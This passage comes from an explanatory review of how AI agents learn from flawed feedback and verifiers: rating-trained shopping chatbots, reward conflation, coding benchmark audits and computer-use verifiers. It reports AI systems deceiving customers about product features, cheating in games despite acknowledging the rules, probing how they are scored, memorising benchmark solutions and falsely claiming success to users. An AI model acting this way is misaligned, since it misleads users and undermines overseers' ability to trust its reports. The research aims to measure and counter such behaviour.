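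In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot sees a table of features, while the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the feedback for training. When it rated the chatbot right after each conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose during training, but the average utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but none did.

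The researchers also trained chatbots on ratings given in hindsight. The simulated customer made a decision, saw the language model's simulation of what would follow, such as whether the product met the requirement, and only then gave a rating. Both satisfaction and utility rose. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence those inaccuracies by what it tells the customer. Decoupled approval relied on a similar independence.

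They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and they could return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
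| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, but the one trained on immediate ratings left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot, although a sample of 100 could miss a weak one. How well a rating predicts the outcome therefore seems to depend on how the chatbot was trained.

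The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect in a shopping benchmark. After training on human-style feedback, more than 80% of the chatbot's responses received the highest rating, a 48% increase. The chatbot also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

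### A step that earns almost as much as the goal

Even an evaluator who sees everything and predicts the future correctly can give feedback that misleads the agent, because people often prefer a situation for what they expect to follow from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which may keep cooking vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

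They distinguish the reward r of a state from its value V, which also counts the rewards that the best policy can expect afterwards, measured against its long-run average. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × r + β × V

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states: a common state, a step towards the goal, and the goal. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the step, and each try succeeds with a small probability ε. From the step, it can stay or move to the goal. After the goal, it always returns to the common state. The table uses ε = 0.01, a reward of 100 at the goal and a conflation of 5%, and measures values relative to the common state.

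| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The step has a high value because the goal comes next. An agent that always moves on spends 98% of its time in the common state, so its learned reward averages only about 1.02. If it stays on the step, it gets 3.9 every time. Training on the learned reward therefore teaches it to stay there forever, with a true reward of −1 per time step instead of 0.97. With these numbers, a conflation of just over 2% is enough to make staying the better choice under the learned reward.

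Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this result if the goal's reward M is large enough and ε is small enough. In their proof, ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states and can easily revisit a state with high value and low reward.

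A second theorem explains how a standard algorithm could learn such a reward. It makes four assumptions:

- People compare pairs of single moves that begin in the same state.
- The comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states.
- The algorithm has unlimited data.
- People judge a move by the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to, but the algorithm assumes that they consider only reward.

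Both moves begin in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels out. People's choices depend only on the values of the states where the moves end. The algorithm interprets these values as rewards, so the reward it learns is exactly V plus a constant. With this reward, the agent in the three-state example stays on the step whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. If people compare longer sequences, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

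There is some evidence that people judge a short sequence of behaviour by more than the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on how far each sequence falls short of the best behaviour fits people's choices between sequences better than one based on the sum of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that people rarely ignore the value of the state in which a sequence ends. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training evaluators and changing how researchers ask for preferences, so that people's choices fit the model the algorithm assumes.

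Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but did not run a new one. An agent that had learned its reward from human feedback had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Early in treatment, a patient might resist washing their hands for a minute, and a learned reward could treat this as an achievement. The therapist could then collect more reward by repeating the exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would no longer need treatment.

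An agent that takes a high reward to mean it has finished would make a similar mistake. Suppose the learned reward equals V, so the agent receives 97.1 for the step and 99.0 for the goal. If it always moves on, it reaches both equally often, so only half of its rewards above 90 come from reaching the goal. Once it has been trained to stay on the step, it receives 97.1 every time and never reaches the goal.

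The agent could tell the step from the goal if it knew these numbers exactly. But comparisons determine the learned reward only up to a constant, so they don't establish which number means "finished". A small error in the estimates could also reverse the order of 97.1 and 99.0.

Feedback can also teach the right behaviour without showing whether the task is complete. Suppose people rate each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. The best action then always gets 0, whether it is an early step or the last one. Marklund and colleagues note that using these ratings as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, although agents trained on approximate ratings did poorly in experiments. An agent with perfect ratings could learn from a 0 that it had chosen well, but not whether any work remained.

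## Coding and computer-use agents graded by tests

Because a computer can run a program and check the result, developers train many language models with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier (a program or another model) scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the verifier usually runs unit tests, which call part of the program with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

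Usually, the score goes to the training algorithm and doesn't appear in the text the model reads. The model can draw a conclusion from a score only if someone shows it the score or it runs the tests itself.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a coding agent solves 30% of its problems. One set of tests passes 90% of correct solutions, and another passes 50%. Both pass 20% of wrong solutions. The table shows Bayes' rule applied to 1,000 solutions.

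| | Tests pass 90% of correct solutions | Tests pass 50% of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that pass | 270 | 150 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 140 | 140 |
| Probability that a passing solution is correct | 66% | 52% |
| Probability that a failing solution is correct | 5% | 21% |

The second set passes no more wrong solutions than the first, but a pass is weaker evidence because a smaller share of the passing solutions are correct. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 2.5. The stricter scale in the warehouse had the opposite effect because it cut rewards for failure more than rewards for success. Tests that require an irrelevant detail, such as a particular function name, can reject correct solutions without catching any more wrong ones.

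### How often verifiers are wrong

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They found that whether a verifier mostly rejects correct work or mostly accepts wrong work depends on what it checks and who built it.

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Small differences in set-up can greatly change how many correct answers these programs reject. Four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

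Language models that act as verifiers tend instead to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 30% of answers were correct, an answer the language model accepted would have a 52% chance of being correct, about the same as one that passed the second set of tests above.

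Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they share many errors. The house robot had the same problem when a fault affected what it observed from every room.

Unit tests cover only some inputs, so they often accept wrong programs. In one experiment, an automated attacker looked for patches (changes to a program's code) that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. This figure is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests. Ordinary wrong solutions could pass much less often, unless training leads the agent to look for the gaps.

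Even a checker that never makes a mistake may check the wrong thing. Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, and they can change as the model improves. One verifier without an answer key went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model producing them became stronger. If it accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The warehouse scale became less informative in the same way when the robot started packing different boxes.

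### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code. It succeeds if its version passes tests that it never sees. A programmer on the project wrote those tests to check one particular solution.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

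- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
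- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 problems, which it chose because models often failed them. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

These flaws mainly make failures less reliable as evidence, but they also affect what a pass means. Suppose that only 5% of correct solutions happen to use the function name that a test requires, while a model that remembers the original solution always uses it. If the model remembers one problem in ten and solves all the others correctly, 69% of its passes on such tests come from memory. OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, the model's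 reasoning mentioned the version of the software in which the developers had added the required parameter.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these more closely and confirmed 200 (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

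Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of it. On those tasks, the model may have passed weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or known the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

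### Scoring the work and the result separately

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to grade, because nobody can write a unit test for most things people do on the web. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built from language models that examine the agent's actions and screenshots. The verifier gives two scores. The process score, from 0 to 1, is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria for the task. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise.

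Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in an online shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the site requires a login and the agent has no password. It gets full marks for process, because it did everything it could, and 0 for outcome, because the cart is empty. A single score would have to either reward the agent for a task it didn't complete or penalise it for something beyond its control.

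A high process score is weak evidence that the user got what they wanted. When GPT-5 attempted 597 web tasks, the verifier judged the process successful in 63.5% of them and the outcome successful in only 39.9%. So in at least 23.6% of the tasks, the verifier judged that the agent worked well but did not achieve the goal.

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues compared its outcome scores with human judgments of 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by contractors. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

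κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two people agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. The table compares the new verifier with two earlier ones. Each cell gives the result for the experts' labels, then for the contractors'. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a positive verdict, calculated from the two error rates.

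| Verifier | κ | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31, 0.13 | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 1.7, 1.5 |
| WebJudge | 0.44, 0.26 | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 3.0, 2.2 |
| New verifier | 0.64, 0.58 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 68, 8.6 |

The contractors agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53 to 0.57, so the new verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It accepts few failures but rejects almost a third of successes, so a positive verdict is much stronger evidence than a negative one. The ratio of 68 is very uncertain because, with so few runs, an error rate of 1% represents about one verdict.

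The human labels also contain mistakes. After judging each run, the contractors read the verifier's reasons and could revise their judgments. They changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One contractor had given an agent credit for finding a list of maps, then noticed that the agent never gave the list to the user. The contractors may have deferred to the verifier in some cases, so their higher agreement with it after the revisions is weaker evidence of its accuracy than their agreement before.

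Rosset and colleagues also found that the verifier was too lenient when one model wrote the criteria and applied them in the same step. The model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. The researchers therefore had it write the criteria from the task alone, before giving it the agent's actions.

An accurate outcome score can also reward bad reasoning. *RAGEN* (2025) describes an agent that pushed a box onto its target in the puzzle game Sokoban, although its plans relied on false assumptions about how the game worked. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that this happens more often when there are fewer answer options. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer, while the other half are guesses. With four options, 80% of the rewarded attempts are sound, and with ten options, 91% are. The reward correctly shows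 that the answer is right, but not that the same reasoning would work on another problem.

### Winning by a shortcut

An agent can also earn its reward by a method that the designer would not accept. Researchers usually detect this by reading records of what agents did or having another model read them, and both methods miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead builds opportunities to cheat into a collection of text-based games, with code that records whenever a model takes one. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model cheated.

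They tested 12 models on 21 games. Across four kinds of cheating, the models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. A model's rate for one kind of cheating poorly predicted its rate for another. GLM-5.1's rates, for example, ranged from 5.7% to 60%.

In further tests with five models, cheating mostly became more common as the games became harder. A win at a hard game is therefore weaker evidence of skill, because honest wins are rarer and cheating is more common. Suppose a model wins an easy game honestly 80% of the time and by cheating 5% of the time. About 94% of its wins are honest. If it wins a hard game honestly 20% of the time and by cheating 15% of the time, only about 57% of its wins are honest. These figures are invented because Roth and colleagues report the share of runs that involved cheating,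 not the share of wins.

Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, a model that cheated once almost always cheated again, so ten wins from such a run are not independent evidence that the model can play the game.

The standard instructions told the models to follow the rules of the game but did not say which files they could open. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity, or exploit a bug without recognising it. They argue that much of the cheating was deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. Agents may also investigate how they are scored, as Cohen's agent did with its camera. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a real security incident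 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### What training on a noisy verifier teaches

A verifier that makes mistakes can still train a model well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this for GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

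advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts every answer equally often, whether right or wrong, neither kind has a higher advantage on average. What matters is the difference

J = P(reward | right answer) − P(reward | wrong answer)

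On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. In their simplified model, the probability p of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of each training step. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. In the coding example, J is 0.7 for the first set of tests and 0.3 for the second, so both would improve the agent, the second more slowly. The formula also implies that a model that never gives a right answer can't start to learn, because p stays at 1.

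J is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1, so in this model an agent can learn from a verifier only if a reward is at least weak evidence of success. But the speed of learning is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is. Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and another accepts 30% and 2%. If half the answers are right, the agent learns at nearly the same speed from both, even though the likelihood ratio of a reward is 1.5 for the first verifier and 15 for the second.

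Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The theory also predicts that these errors delay learning without changing the final accuracy. But training ends at some point, and Gupta and Joshi report lower final scores in the same experiments. The model scored 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

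Other experiments found that models tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states the optimistic view in its title. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes using the verifier's two error rates to correct for its errors, much like the surrogate rewards for a noisy channel.

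This research assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. If the verifier also accepts wrong answers that have a recognisable feature, the model can learn to produce that feature, and J can fall to 0 even if it starts high. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with a sound checker answered 85.6% of problems correctly. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a certain word, the trained model answered only 0.6% correctly. A feature that was rewarded only half the time had no such effect, because correct answers still earned enough by comparison.

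The same thing happens with unaltered verifiers. When researchers trained a model against a language-model judge on maths problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted.

Errors can also inflate the reward without harming what the model learns. In another study in the review, weak unit tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Training still succeeded, but the reward overstated how often the model's programs worked.

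### Learning from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported large gains for the Qwen2.5-Math models after training with random or even incorrect rewards. A verifier that assigns rewards by tossing a coin has a J of 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. Later researchers have tried to explain the gains.

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the test questions and training made them more likely to recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for this process inside the network. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and traces the change to particular layers. The before-and-after comparison alone can't distinguish an answer the model remembered from one it learned to work out during training.

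*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews another explanation, in which an asymmetry in the training algorithm strengthens whatever answers the model already gives most often. This could raise accuracy. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on seven questions out of ten, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other three questions, it gives the right answer 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. If its most common answer were right on only three questions, with the same percentages, accuracy would fall from 32% to 30%.

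The gains may also be less general than they first appeared. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites a study that attributed them to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In that study's experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. The paper concludes that researchers still understand little about how this kind of training works.

A model can improve under a reward that has a likelihood ratio of 1, so rising accuracy doesn't show that the reward distinguishes success from failure.

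False rewards can also help a model that reads them. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model received messages about its reward and could revise its answers, but its weights did not change. It did better with false messages than with none, though worse than with messages based on a majority vote of its own answers. The paper suggests that on hard questions, where the model was usually wrong, a message that its answer was incorrect happened to be true and led it to reconsider. On easy questions, it tended to return to the same answer whatever the message.

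### Can an agent judge its own success?

An agent working for a user usually receives no reward. It must decide from its own evidence whether it has finished, and training on outcomes may not teach it to do this well.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gather evidence before answering. In one task, an agent looks for a red cylinder under one of four cups. It lifts two cups and doesn't find it. If the agent then names one of the other two without lifting it, it has a 50% chance of being right. A correct guess earns the same reward as an answer based on evidence.

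The researchers had the agents list the remaining possible answers before each action. Untrained agents often ignored their own lists. When the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers, they still gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task. Two standard training algorithms that rewarded only correct final answers slightly lowered average accuracy.

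In these tasks, a simulator can calculate the exact probability of every answer from what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues used these probabilities to score each action. When two cups remain possible, an agent that names one scores about −7.4, even if it guesses right, and an agent that lifts another cup scores about 0. The table shows how often correct answers had sufficient evidence behind them. For most tasks, evidence was sufficient if the best-supported answer had a probability of at least 0.95.

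| Model | Correct answers with sufficient evidence, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 81% |

For two of the untrained models, then, about half the rewards for correct answers would have gone to answers that the evidence did not yet support. After training, the agents rarely answered while they considered several answers possible, and their accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average.

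The agents became better at acting on their beliefs, but their beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. In the table-top tasks, a trained agent that had narrowed its list to one answer by the end was right only 57% of the time. Even when the evidence was sufficient, it was right only 70% of the time because it had misread some of what it saw.

An extra reward for accurate lists didn't raise the agents' accuracy. On turns where one model had listed a single answer too early, it answered 95% of the time when trained with the extra reward and 44% when trained without it. With the extra reward, the model seems to have learned to treat its own list as settled.

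The method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and calculate each one's probability, which nobody can do for most programming tasks. A coding agent can instead write and run its own tests. These add evidence, but they may repeat any misunderstanding the agent has of the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the original programmer's correct solution.

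An agent may also claim to have finished when it hasn't. Rosset and colleagues list unsupported claims of success and invented details among the avoidable mistakes of computer-use agents. One agent read a research summary that reported an improvement of 2.8% and told the user it was 6.2%. Their verifier therefore scores each run twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots, and examines any differences. When a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the verifier relies on the screenshot.

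OpenAI has tried training models to report their own shortcomings. After its answer, the model writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions or took any shortcuts. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This removes a reason to hide a failure, but a model can confess only what it has noticed. The judge of the confession also needs a way to find out what the model did, so this second reward can also be wrong.

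Suppose the coding agent from the first example confesses to 40% of its wrong solutions and mistakenly confesses to 5% of its correct ones. A solution without a confession is then 40% likely to be correct, up from 30%. If it also passes the first set of tests, the probability is 75%, compared with 66% for a pass alone. This assumes the agent is equally likely to notice a mistake whether or not the tests catch it. If the agent overlooks the same unusual inputs that the tests omit, it will believe that most of the wrong solutions that pass are correct, and the absence of a confession will raise the probability less.
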